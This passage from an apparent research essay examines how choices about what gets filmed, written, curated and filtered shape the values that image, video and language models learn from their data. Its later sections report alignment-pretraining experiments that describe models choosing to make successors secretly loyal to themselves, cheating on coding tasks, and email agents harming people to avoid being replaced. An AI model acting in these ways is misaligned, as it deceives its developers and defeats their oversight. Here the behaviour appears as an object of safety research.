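Part of the reason is that not everyone who was asked to teach did so in the way the pedagogic model predicts. That model fit only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did, whereas the literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people who were just doing the task. When a simulation had 70% of demonstrators follow the pedagogic model, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain why the pedagogic robot lost its lead, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. Giving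 the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's moves more accurately did not help. Milli and Dragan prove that a model can be better at predicting behaviour and worse at inferring the preferences behind it. This is another reason not to treat correctly predicted routes in Google Maps as proof that an algorithm has learned what drivers want.

A model can make a similar mistake about the choice to film. In the example of people who prize shared meals, suppose a model receives ten random clips from an always-on camera, none of which shows a meal. If it wrongly treats each clip as one the wearer chose to film, it will count each as 2 to 1 evidence that the wearer doesn't care about meals. After ten clips, it will put the odds that the wearer is indifferent at about 1,000 to 1, although the footage contains no evidence either way. To avoid this mistake, a model trained on a mixed corpus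 such as HumanNet would need to be told, or be able to infer, who decided to film each clip and how.

### Things people rarely mention

Example two was based on the assumption that nobody films washing-up. Researchers who study text use the term *reporting bias* for this kind of gap between how often something happens and how often people mention it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) measured it in about a trillion words from the web. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was about 15 times as common as "was on time". People wrote "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have more losers than winners.

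Reporting bias has caused errors in AI systems before. Gordon and Van Durme relate that Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its knowledge base from that time was. A model that treated cooking videos as a full record of kitchen life could similarly infer that nobody washes dishes, because the videos tend to leave that out.

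However, people's choices about what to mention can show what matters to them, even when those choices mislead us about how often things happen. We can't infer from "was late" that people are usually late, but the phrase is common partly because people expect punctuality and care when someone is late. Gordon and Van Durme propose that people are more likely to report things they value, even when these are unsurprising. Reports of forest fires in California, for example, mention the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but rarely the number of chipmunks killed. If they are right, choosing to mention something is evidence of what a person values in much the same way as choosing to film a meal.

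How often people choose to record something can show that it matters to them, but not whether they want it or dread it. People write about murder because it is terrible and about winning because it is nice, and counts alone wouldn't show which one to encourage. In text, the surrounding words usually make this clear, but a silent video of a car crash that someone chose to upload may not.

Text also reveals some of what people leave unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme point out that a sentence like "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses usually break. People can reveal preferences in the same way. A cook who never films the sink might still apologise for the dishes behind them, which is evidence that they think a kitchen should be clean.

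Reporting bias also affects image captions. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) studied LAION, a collection of billions of captioned images from the web. People posting a photo tend to write "at the game today!" rather than how many people are standing behind the field. After searching for terms such as "left of" and "under" and checking a sample by hand, the researchers estimate that only about 0.1% of the captions describe where one thing is relative to another. They also tested openly available CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and found that spatial reasoning did not improve with more data or larger models. Models of five different sizes scored between 26% and 31% on a test in which guessing would score 25%.

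Asking people for the missing information worked much better. Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from COCO, an earlier dataset, 2 of the 100 captions mentioned something that was absent, and 2 described what came before or after the scene. When the instructions asked for such details, these numbers rose to 52 and 44. Asking for one kind of information did not bring out the others. For example, instructions that requested counts and positions produced only one caption about what came before or after the scene.

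These results show that people leave out things they could easily have described, and that collecting more of the same captions doesn't fill the gap. They measure what models can do, not whether models understand what people want, but preferences that seem too obvious to mention may be missing for the same reason. If so, developers could ask camera wearers what they were trying to avoid or why they redid something. Kamath and colleagues did not try this with preferences.

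### Filming for an audience

The 50 to 1 odds for a filmed meal depended on people filming what they value. But many people who publish videos want attention, money or status. Gordon and Van Durme note that even ordinary writers feel pressure to be interesting, which pushes them towards some subjects even when those subjects are rare in life.

Suppose meal videos become popular, and people who don't care about shared meals start filming 40% of their meals to please their followers, and 0.6% of everything else. People who value shared meals film as they did before. Meals now make up about 40% of the first group's clips and 50% of the second group's, so the evidence one filmed meal gives that a person values shared meals falls from 50 to 1 to about 1.25 to 1. Paying for clips of a named task can have the same effect, because a person who loves a tidy house and a person who needs the money will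 both upload a video of wiping a table.

Popular clips are still evidence of what their makers expect an audience to watch. They reflect human preferences, though not always the ones that matter most. For example, people watch car crashes they would hate to be in. A model that learned only from what gets filmed for views might learn much more about what holds people's attention than about how they want to live.

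In the experiments by Ho and colleagues, demonstrators earned a larger bonus when the observer learned the truth, so they had good reason to be informative. A cook on a video platform instead earns money when people keep watching, and may get more viewers by flipping a pancake over their shoulder than by showing when it is done. The better learning from "showing" data is therefore good evidence about sincere tutorials but weaker evidence about entertainment that includes cooking.

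Cameras can change behaviour even if nobody is trying to teach or entertain. Goldman and Tsotsos discuss *apprehension bias*, in which people act differently because they know someone is observing them. In photographs, they may pose or look different. The derivation above ignored this because it assumed that recording an event doesn't change it. Suppose that people who don't care about a clean kitchen wash up after 80% of meals when they know the camera is on, rather than 30%. Three observations of washing-up then favour "values a clean kitchen" by only about 1.7 to 1, instead of 32 to 1.

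Always-on footage loses some of its advantage when people know about the camera, especially if it belongs to their employer. Goldman and Tsotsos describe this bias but don't measure it, and it may fade over a long shift as the wearer forgets about the camera. People who upload videos also know they are being recorded, and they can reshoot until the performance looks right.

An always-on camera doesn't remove another kind of selection, because it records only people who volunteer to wear it. People who volunteer to take photographs for datasets may differ from the general population in where they live and how well off they are, which Goldman and Tsotsos call *volunteer bias*. If tidy people are more willing to wear a camera at home, a model could overestimate how much people in general care about clean kitchens, even if it correctly infers what each wearer cares about.

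Performances still give some evidence about values, though not always about the performer's own preferences. Someone who wipes the counter only when the camera is on probably doesn't mind crumbs, but expects other people to. That expectation is worth learning for a robot that will work in other people's kitchens.

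## What has human selection put into image and video datasets?

The earlier odds for filmed meals assumed an ideal learner that knows how people choose what to film. Computer vision offers a more realistic test, because researchers often train models on photographs without labels or captions to explain what a picture shows or why someone took it. If such a model still benefits from the photographer's choices, then an ordinary neural network can use the information that selection adds to the data.

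In *Position*, Lao (2026) argues that human selection routinely shapes datasets, and that people still supervise a model that learns from unlabelled data. When an object sits in the middle of a photo, a photographer wanted it there, and whoever built the dataset thought the photo worth including. Lao searched Google Images for "tiger" and "cup". Most of the tigers were centred and in standard poses, and many of the cups had their handles on the right. The handles may reflect a very modest preference, since most people drink with their right hand.

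Image datasets also differ from one another in recognizable ways. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a network to identify which of three large datasets an image came from. It was right 82% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A model given only a machine-written description of each image still reached 66%, so much of the difference lies in the subject matter. YFCC, drawn from Flickr, has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp, drawn from the wider web, has many digital graphics.

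Models reproduce these habits. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each dataset, and a network correctly identified which generator had made an image 78% of the time. This is good evidence that selection affects what models learn, but weaker evidence that preferences do, because part of the pattern is trivial (the Flickr photos are darker, for example) and part comes from dataset builders' rules rather than from what photographers cared about.

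### How framing helps a model learn

In *self-supervised learning*, researchers make a training exercise out of the data itself. One common exercise starts by cutting two random pieces, or crops, out of the same photo. The model turns each crop into a list of numbers, and training pushes the two lists to be similar to each other and different from those of other photos. The quantity that training tries to reduce is

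loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

Here s⁺ is the similarity between the two crops, each s⁻ is the similarity between one of them and a crop from another photo, and τ (tau) controls how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. Suppose τ is 0.2 and there is one other photo, with an s⁻ of 0.1. The loss is 0.69 if s⁺ is also 0.1, and falls to 0.02 if s⁺ is 0.9.

This works well with a photo of a dog. One crop might show the head and the other a paw, and the model learns that they belong together. The photographer filled the frame with the dog, so both crops show it even though nobody labelled it. In a photo of a living room, one crop might show the sofa and the other the fridge, and the same training pushes the model to treat sofas and fridges as alike.

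Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020), in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, tested whether the method depends on this kind of framing. They trained the same model on three sets of about 118,000 images each. The first contained everyday scenes from the COCO dataset, the second contained single objects cut out of COCO scenes, and the third was a tenth of ImageNet, whose photos mostly show one thing in the centre. The scores below are average precision, out of 100, at recognising what is in a picture.

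| Training images | Test on whole photos | Test on single objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut out of COCO | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| A tenth of ImageNet | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The cut-outs contain far fewer pixels than the full scenes, but the model trained on them was better at telling single objects apart. Purushwalkam and Gupta concluded that a model trained with cropping learns the wrong thing unless the pictures already centre on objects. The model trained on full scenes did better on whole photos, possibly because a model can do well there by learning which objects tend to appear together.

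A year later, Van Gansbeke, Vandenhende and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Contrastive Methods for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations*, argued that this conclusion was too strong. They also compared equal numbers of images from ImageNet and COCO, which average 1.7 and 7.3 objects per image. When they froze the trained model and added only a simple classifier, each dataset gave better results on tests that resembled it. ImageNet led on pets, 68.9% to 62.6%, and COCO led on types of place, 47.3% to 45.0%. When they trained the whole model further on each new task, COCO matched or slightly beat ImageNet on most tests.

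They found that two crops of one photo rarely show entirely different objects, such as a sofa and a fridge, because each crop covers at least a fifth of the photo and the two usually overlap. The results held up even when they forced the crops to overlap less. Two crops of one photo share the same light, viewpoint and moment, so a model can still learn from matching them. None of this requires a photographer with good judgement. However, *Object-Aware Cropping for Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that cropping around objects works significantly better than cropping scenes at random, so framing seems to help.

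Van Gansbeke and colleagues also trained a model on 90,000 images filmed from cars, the closest of their datasets to passive capture. After further training on labelled street scenes, it scored 70.1 at marking out cars, roads and people, the same as the ImageNet model. A model with no earlier training scored 65.0. For this task, monotonous driving footage was as useful as photographs that people had composed and selected.

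Lao's evidence concerns DINO, a family of self-supervised models from Meta. As the training data grows, their accuracy on ImageNet rises if the data centres on objects, but drops if the data becomes more generic. Lao attributes the drop to using a method designed for pictures with one main object on pictures that don't have one. This may be right, but ImageNet also consists of centred objects, so we would expect some drop simply because the training images no longer resemble the test images.

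### Curated against uncurated data

Larger experiments compare curated images with a random sample from the same source. For *DINOv2* (2023), researchers at Meta collected 1.2 billion web images and searched them for pictures similar to those in established datasets, including ImageNet and a collection of landmarks. Together, the matches and the established datasets contained 142 million images. The researchers trained one model on this set and another on 142 million images drawn at random from the 1.2 billion, for the same number of steps.

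The curated set scored higher than the random images on most tests, with 85.8% against 83.3% on ImageNet and 82.3% against 68.0% at identifying species of plants and animals. On ImageNet-A, which contains photos that earlier classifiers got wrong, it scored 73.9% against 59.4%. The two were nearly level at recognising types of place, and the random images scored slightly higher at labelling every pixel of a scene, 48.5 to 47.7.

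For the successor model, *DINOv3* (2025), Meta started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and tried two kinds of curation separately. One searches for images similar to those in hand-picked datasets, as before. The other groups all the images by appearance and samples more evenly across the groups, so that common subjects don't crowd out rare ones. The table shows scores out of 100 from a shortened training run.

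| Training images | ImageNet | Objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet) | Species (iNaturalist) | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pool | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Evenly sampled groups | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Similar to hand-picked datasets | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Final mixture | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Sampling images evenly, without any list of approved pictures, accounts for nearly all of the improvement on landmarks and about two thirds of it on species. But it also removes some of the evidence left by human selection. If people post a thousand sunsets for every drain cover, that ratio is some evidence of what they like to look at, and sampling evenly shrinks it. The model gets better at recognising things partly because the curators discard information about what people chose to post. Better scores from curated data are therefore a poor guide to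 whether the data contains more value signals.

Imitating hand-picked datasets also gained only 0.4 points on objects in unusual positions. That fits Lao's account, since learning from conventional framing should help least with unusual framing.

Curation can also seem more useful than it is when the curators pick data that resembles the tests. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained a video model to predict hidden parts of clips. Their largest source was a YouTube collection of 316 million scenes, from which they kept the 115 million most like four existing video datasets. The curated scenes raised average accuracy on six tests by 1.4 points.

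On four of the tests, curation helped mainly with the three whose training videos the curators had used as targets. With the smaller of two models, it added 3.3 points on COIN (a set of instructional videos), 2.2 on a test of simple hand actions and 1.7 on a broad test of human activities, but only 0.2 on ImageNet, which was not a target. With the larger model, scores on the three target tests rose by 1.2 to 2.0 points, and the ImageNet score fell by 0.1. Assran and colleagues kept the test videos themselves out of the pool, but most of the benefit still seems to come from training on material similar to the test.

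Curation also helped when Assran and colleagues trained the larger model for much longer on a mixture of sources. The version with uncurated YouTube video stopped improving about two thirds of the way through, while the version with curated video kept improving.

Some new datasets are still built by matching images to earlier datasets. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a corpus of 161 million images, about five sixths of which came from searching two billion web images for ones similar to curated datasets. The judgements of the people who built those earlier datasets therefore still shape new models. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) describes the DINOv2 data as closely aligned with classic vision tests and uses a less curated web collection instead. As the data grew from one billion to eight billion images, the average score on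 a set of visual question-answering tests rose from 51.0 to 55.2.

Discarding video footage can do more harm than good. *VidaForge* (2026) scored 716,000 clips for exposure, movement, visual appeal and on-screen text, removed near-duplicates, and rejected about half of the clips. It then trained models from scratch on four selections, using about 580,000 clips in each run, counting repeats. Some models trained on the whole mixed pool once, while others trained on half as many clips twice.

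| Training clips | Generated video (VBench) | Recognising hand actions |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed pool, seen once | 60.6 | 16.3% |
| Selected half, seen twice | 59.7 | 15.7% |
| Random half, seen twice | 59.5 | 15.3% |
| Rejected half, seen twice | 59.4 | 15.1% |

The selected clips did slightly better than random ones, but the whole pool, including the clips the filter had rejected, did best. The differences are small and come from short runs in which the video generator couldn't yet produce coherent video, but the whole pool beat the selected half in all three pairs of runs for each kind of model. None of the filters looked for what people in the clips cared about, so a clip of someone patiently redoing a crooked seam could fail because the room was dark.

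### Looking as a kind of choosing

Lao concedes that some of the useful structure in images has nothing to do with human choices. For example, the parts of an object move together, and nearby things shift more than distant ones when the camera moves. A model can learn from both even if nobody selected the footage.

Purushwalkam and Gupta found that motion can partly replace framing. They followed regions from one video frame to a later one and trained the model to match the two views, instead of relying only on crops of single frames. This raised the score on the single-object test from 70.9 to 75.9, about the same as the score of the model trained on cut-out objects. An always-on camera records a lot of such motion, so a model may be able to learn what objects are from its footage without a photographer framing them.

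A person wearing a head camera also frames the video to some extent, because the camera points wherever the head turns, and people usually turn towards what they are working on. When Zhang Li, the seamstress, lifts a seam to inspect it, she brings it closer to the camera and often nearer the centre of the picture, much as a photographer might. In that sense, her attention partly curates the video, whereas a fixed camera on the factory ceiling would show the seam no more prominently than the floor.

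In a made-up example, a baby is asleep in the corner of a kitchen. Someone worried about the baby faces that corner 10% of the time, and someone unconcerned 2% of the time. A random frame from a head camera is therefore five times as likely to show the baby if the wearer is worried, so seeing the baby is evidence of worry. A ceiling camera would show the baby in every frame, whoever was in the kitchen. A model could still infer the worry from that footage, but only if it detected which way the person was facing.

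Strictly, head direction is behavioural evidence rather than selection evidence, because turning your head is an action, not a decision to record. A long look is also only one choice, however many frames it fills, and a wearer's eyes can move while the head stays still. At work, the task determines much of where people look. Someone at a sewing machine has to watch the needle whether they love sewing or hate it. Like a mention in text, a look doesn't show whether the person wants the thing or fears it.

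People rarely publish first-person videos of ordinary life. Assran and colleagues used EPIC-Kitchens, a dataset of kitchen work filmed from head cameras, as one of their target datasets. Only 13,000 of their 316 million YouTube scenes, or about one in 24,000, fell into the groups that matched it. The researchers gave these scenes extra weight. The count depends on how their software measures similarity from a single frame, but it suggests that uploaded video leaves out most of what a cook sees.

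Their model nevertheless transferred well to such footage. After pretraining mostly on uploaded videos and some extra training on the task, it predicted what a person in a kitchen would do next. The right action was among its five guesses about 40% of the time, a 44% improvement on the previous best result. As with the routes in Google Maps, a correct prediction doesn't show that the model represents what the person wants.

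### Robustness, fairness and people

Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022) make the best-known case for leaving images uncurated in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*. They trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a billion random public Instagram images, without filtering them or adjusting the mix. A sample of the images came from 192 countries. Across more than 50 tests, they found the model more robust, fairer and less prone to harmful errors than models trained with labels or on object-centred datasets such as ImageNet.

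Fairness is closer to values than species recognition is. If curators mostly choose pictures of wealthy homes, a model may fail to recognise a stove in a poor one, and a broader sample could fix that. But treating people equally well is different from learning what they want. Goyal and colleagues' model was also far larger than most of its rivals, so it is harder to tell how much the uncurated images contributed. They note that smaller models may learn only the most common subjects in such data.

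Later results are less favourable to uncurated images, at least on robustness. In the DINOv2 comparison, the model trained on random web images did much worse on ImageNet-A than the one trained on curated images, and also worse than the one trained on ImageNet alone. The comparison used fewer images and a smaller model than Goyal and colleagues did, and it didn't test fairness, so their fairness finding may still hold.

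Somebody took each "uncurated" Instagram image and chose to post it, so these images were not passively captured. Goyal and colleagues removed the dataset builder's choices but kept the photographers' choices, which are more interesting for learning about preferences. They suggest that images from the wild may contain information about people's general interests.

Satellite images are a better example of data without a photographer. In *Less Is More*, Astruc, Gonthier and colleagues (2026) started with 2.2 million images covering the Earth's land and coasts, and used software to choose 1% of them, favouring images that differed from the others and had varied content. With the same amount of training, a model trained on that 1% scored 2.4 points higher on classification and 2.2 points higher at marking out regions than one trained on the full archive. A model trained on a random 1% spread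 evenly across the same geography did worse than the full-archive model on both tasks.

Selection can improve a model even when no person framed the images. A satellite photographs deserts regardless of human interest, and dropping repetitive pictures of sand leaves more training time for everything else. Some of the benefit of curating Instagram or YouTube probably also comes from removing repetition. If so, that benefit isn't evidence that the chosen pictures carry more information about what people value.

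The tests may be unable to detect such information. *PASS* (Asano, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2021) is a dataset of 1.4 million Flickr photos with no people in them. Software removed pictures of people, and paid annotators then looked for any it had missed. Models trained on the remaining photos did about as well on new tasks as models trained on ImageNet, even at estimating human poses after further training on labelled examples. Removing people from ImageNet itself also made almost no difference.

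Those photos still reflect their photographers' choices, and a tidy garden can reveal a preference even when the gardener isn't in the picture. But they don't show anyone making a choice, yet the scores barely changed. A test of value signals would have to measure something else. For example, it could measure whether a model can tell that a cook is unhappy with a torn dumpling, and whether it learns this better from published cooking videos or from a camera left running in the kitchen.

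## What does filtering web data do to the values in it?

Language models allow a more direct test of value signals than image models do, because researchers can change a model's training text and then ask how it would act in a difficult situation. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. They all compared kinds of writing, some by people and some by AI models, and none replaced writing with sensor recordings. Their experiments can show whether the content of a corpus affects a model's values, but not whether footage from an always-on camera would do worse than text.

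Developers almost always *filter* web data before training on it, which means removing part of a corpus by a rule, a trained classifier or human review. Filtering adds a second choice to the author's choice to publish. A cook decides to publish a post about dumplings, and then a developer who has probably never read it sets the criteria for which posts to keep.

### What filters keep

Some filters reuse readers' choices. OpenWebText2, for example, contains pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. An upvote is a value signal because somebody thought the page was worth other people's time, but it doesn't show whether they found it true, funny or outrageous. A *quality classifier* instead learns from text that a developer considers good, and scores other pages by how much they resemble it.

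Developers often use a model such as CLIP to score how well each caption fits its picture, and drop the picture-caption pairs with low scores. This favours captions that name visible things. A photo of a lopsided cake should score well with the caption "a cake on a table" and may score badly with "she made it herself", although we learn more from the second caption about why somebody kept the photo.

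Safety filters remove material that a developer doesn't want a model to learn. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical recent set of filters, which removes duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal data.

Filtering can make evidence of a person's values much rarer without making each piece of it weaker. In a made-up example, two people each publish 1,000 pages. The one who cares a lot about fair treatment writes 100 complaints, and the one who cares less writes 20. A complaint on a randomly chosen page is therefore evidence, by 5 to 1, that its author cares a lot about fairness. A filter then keeps 5% of complaints and 20% of everything else, which leaves the first person with 5 complaints among 185 pages and the second with 1 among 197. The ratio is still about 5 to 1, but complaints have fallen from one in ten of the first person's pages to one in 37.

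### One pipeline, step by step

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, built a public training set, DCLM-Baseline, and tested the main steps in building it. They started with the 200 billion documents that Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, had collected before 2023. These contain 240 trillion *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model reads. At this stage, the only human choice is the decision by each page's author to publish it.

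Software then extracted the text from each page's code, and fixed rules removed spam and whatever else engineers had decided was junk. The next step removed duplicates. If 300 people copy the cook's recipe onto their own sites, this step removes nearly all the copies. Like even sampling of Instagram photos, that makes the data more varied but discards some evidence of what people liked.

The last step involves the most judgement. Li, Fang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half random web pages. The good examples came from a collection of instructions with answers and from high-scoring posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They kept the 10% of pages the classifier scored highest. The final dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the original pool. The cook's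 post is probably more likely to be kept if it reads like a patient answer to a question than like a diary.

They picked this classifier because it led to the best test scores. On a set of 22 language tasks, a model trained on its selection scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia and 34.7 when they came from OpenWebText2. In smaller experiments, keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it, lowered the model's score slightly, from 27.5 to 26.1.

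Li, Fang and colleagues also found that people's ratings of quality had only limited value for choosing training text, so the pages that raise test scores are not always the ones people think are good. They compared filters on tests of knowledge, reasoning and language, and left safety and fairness mostly to later work.

### Adding stories about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that a corpus shapes a model's behavior. They trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, first on 500 billion tokens of DCLM text and then on 50 billion tokens of longer or higher-quality documents. The training text about AI differed between versions.

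The first version was trained on unfiltered text. For the second, a list of blocked terms flagged about 9% of documents and removed most discussion of AI, including fictional villains such as HAL 9000. The other two were trained on the unfiltered text plus extra documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well when the stakes were high. AI models wrote these extra documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots, and explained in them why the AI had not done the opposite.

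Tice and colleagues then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it either faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. For 2,671 of the questions, based on articles and podcasts, the extra documents covered similar scenarios. The other 1,503 came from textbook material and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned answer.

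| What the model read about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing text about AI helped, but adding good examples helped much more. The model also improved on the textbook questions, so it had not simply memorised answers from matching documents.

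For the last column, all four versions went through the same post-training on about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and were tested with instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The version with good examples kept most of its lead. Surprisingly, the version with bad examples did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training may correct bad behaviour more easily if a model was trained on a lot of it early on. When they instead added the bad examples in a short final stage of pretraining, the model picked the misaligned answer 74% of the time before post-training and 43% afterwards.

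The unfiltered model's 45% baseline is close to the 50% that guessing would give, and its answers depended more on the order of the options than the other models' did. It may have had no firm tendency either way, in which case the good examples gave it a good tendency rather than overcoming a bad one.

The effect was also narrow. The good examples barely changed the model's broad personality traits, such as agreeableness, although they lowered some darker traits before post-training. Using fiction instead, such as *Huckleberry Finn* rewritten to include a kind AI companion, worked much less well. The researchers say this may be mainly because the more successful documents resembled the test questions.

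In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a more demanding test of the same documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 230,000 good examples, a second on 230,000 bad examples and a third on neither. All three then had reasoning training on subjects such as mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

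On the original questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps. On five of seven chat tests, however, the good and bad examples led to similar results, and on one of the others the copy trained on bad examples behaved better. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three copies did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have helped in some chat tests by making alignment more prominent, whether the fictional AI behaved well or badly.

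This seriously challenges the claim that pretraining examples produce good conduct in general. But OpenAI added the documents only after pretraining, and used about 340 million tokens, compared with 5.5 billion in the main version of the earlier experiment. Adding more documents, or adding them earlier, might have had a more lasting effect.

The effect of training on a different kind of document did carry over to agents. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents that discuss a *model spec*, a statement of how a developer wants a model to behave, and then on conversations that follow it. They tested the models as company email agents that discover they may be replaced and could do harm to prevent it. One model's rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% and another's from 54% to 7%. Training without the documents, on conversations that included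 written reasoning, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

A toy experiment from the same work shows how the documents may help. Two copies of a model learned the same preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed more pro-American opinions. The cheese examples fit either value, so the difference came from the written explanations, which silent footage doesn't have.

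### Removing harmful text or explaining it

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Pretraining* that removing the worst cruelty and deceit from training data can backfire. They scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful) and trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures. After safety training, they trained each model further on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training, and measured how often it complied with harmful requests.

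| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text, plus rewritten versions of text scored 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals of harmful requests | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

With tags that flag harmful passages as well, the rate fell to 8.4%. Maini and colleagues argue that a model that has never seen harmful text doesn't learn how to respond to it. The safest text may also cover fewer facts and subjects, so the five-point rise from filtering alone doesn't clearly support their argument. The gains from adding explanations are larger and easier to interpret.

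*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) gives another reason why removing unsafe data may not be enough. A model can combine harmless pieces of knowledge into harmful behaviour, so a corpus with no unsafe content can still produce an unsafe model.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) compared removal with commentary more directly in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. In one version, the model learned nothing from harmful documents. In another, an AI model inserted short first-person reflections into about 10% of documents, judging the preceding text by a written list of values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and added only about half a percent to the corpus.

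Adding reflections from the start of pretraining cut the rate of risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 18 percentage points compared with ordinary training. Filtering brought no such improvement. The models with early reflections also ranked truthfulness and justice highest, whereas the others favoured learning and creativity. In smaller experiments, adding summaries of the documents barely improved how well a model followed the written values, so extra text alone doesn't explain the effect.

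The reflections affected choices in the dilemmas only if post-training used answers written in the same voice. They also had to come early, since adding them at the end of pretraining didn't reduce risky choices. Tice and colleagues, however, found that late examples had most of the benefit of early ones, possibly because their examples closely resembled the test, while Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas that the reflections never targeted. Late training may teach a model what to do in familiar cases without changing what it does in others.

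### Preferences in ordinary writing

In most of these experiments, AI models wrote the text that changed the results. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Implicit Preferences from User-Generated Content*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to learn from existing web text instead. Their method, PUGC, uses text that people did not write as feedback for AI, such as blog posts, reviews and forum answers.

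Suppose a cook has written a post about why dumplings tear. A language model turns the post into a question, such as "How do I stop my dumplings from tearing?", and checks that the post contains enough information to answer it. The model being trained then writes several answers, and a second model scores them against the cook's post. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a pair, and training makes the model more likely to write the higher-scoring one. If the cook insists on resting the dough and never mentions speed, answers that do the same should score higher.

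Tan and colleagues applied this to 60,000 texts, with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the model being trained. They measured how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answers to its own on 805 questions, correcting for GPT-4 Turbo's bias towards long answers.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No further training | 17.11% |
| Standard question set, same training method (DPO) | 26.56% |
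| Standard question set, best rival method (SimPO) | 29.16% |
| PUGC with DPO | 35.93% |

With a weaker starting model, PUGC's advantage over the same training method was only 2 points, 17.57% to 15.60%.

The reference text itself seems to matter. When the scoring model was given it, its verdicts agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's more often, by 6 to 8 points. In a separate test with Goodreads book reviews, a model trained with the reviews as scoring references did better than one trained on the same reviews without using them for scoring.

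It is less clear that the method extracts preferences. A post about dumplings also contains facts, and a scorer with access to those facts will identify more wrong answers even if it captures nothing about what the cook cares about. The judge was also an AI model, GPT-4 Turbo, so the win rate reflects its judgments, which only partly match what people want.

In their main run, Tan and colleagues used texts that another language model had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for quality. When they tried lower-rated and unfiltered texts, quality made relatively little difference, while more text helped a lot. For this purpose, a strict quality filter might remove useful material for little gain.

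### Strong signals of bad or narrow values

A strong value signal can point to values that nobody should want a model to adopt. One web page in the data that Maini and colleagues used shows a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, and notes that such postcards were popular souvenirs. Different people chose to take the photograph, print it and buy it, and those many choices clearly show what they were willing to celebrate. The researchers had an AI model rewrite the page as a conversation in which a parent explains to a child why the lynchings were wrong, so the new version carries a strong signal in the opposite direction.

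Passive capture would not avoid this problem. A shop's security camera might show a guard following Black customers from aisle to aisle, and a model trained on the footage could pick up the guard's prejudice without any text in which someone calls it wrong.

Filters can also make a corpus less representative without making its signals weaker. In another made-up example, two towns publish the same number of pages. Most people in one town want better roads, and most people in the other want more buses. If a quality filter keeps 12% of the first town's pages and 4% of the second's, perhaps because their writing styles differ, the first town supplies 75% of the surviving text. Each page still shows what its author wants, but a model trained on the surviving text could learn to predict that most people want better roads.

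The examples chosen to represent good text can tilt a real corpus in this way. A classifier trained on Reddit explanations may give low scores to dialect, angry testimony or prayer, whatever values they express. Zeng and colleagues cite research showing that visual datasets also underrepresent some demographic groups and regions, although filters are only one possible cause. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) argues more generally that a model is not value-neutral even before post-training, because pretraining already reflects the norms and omissions of its data.

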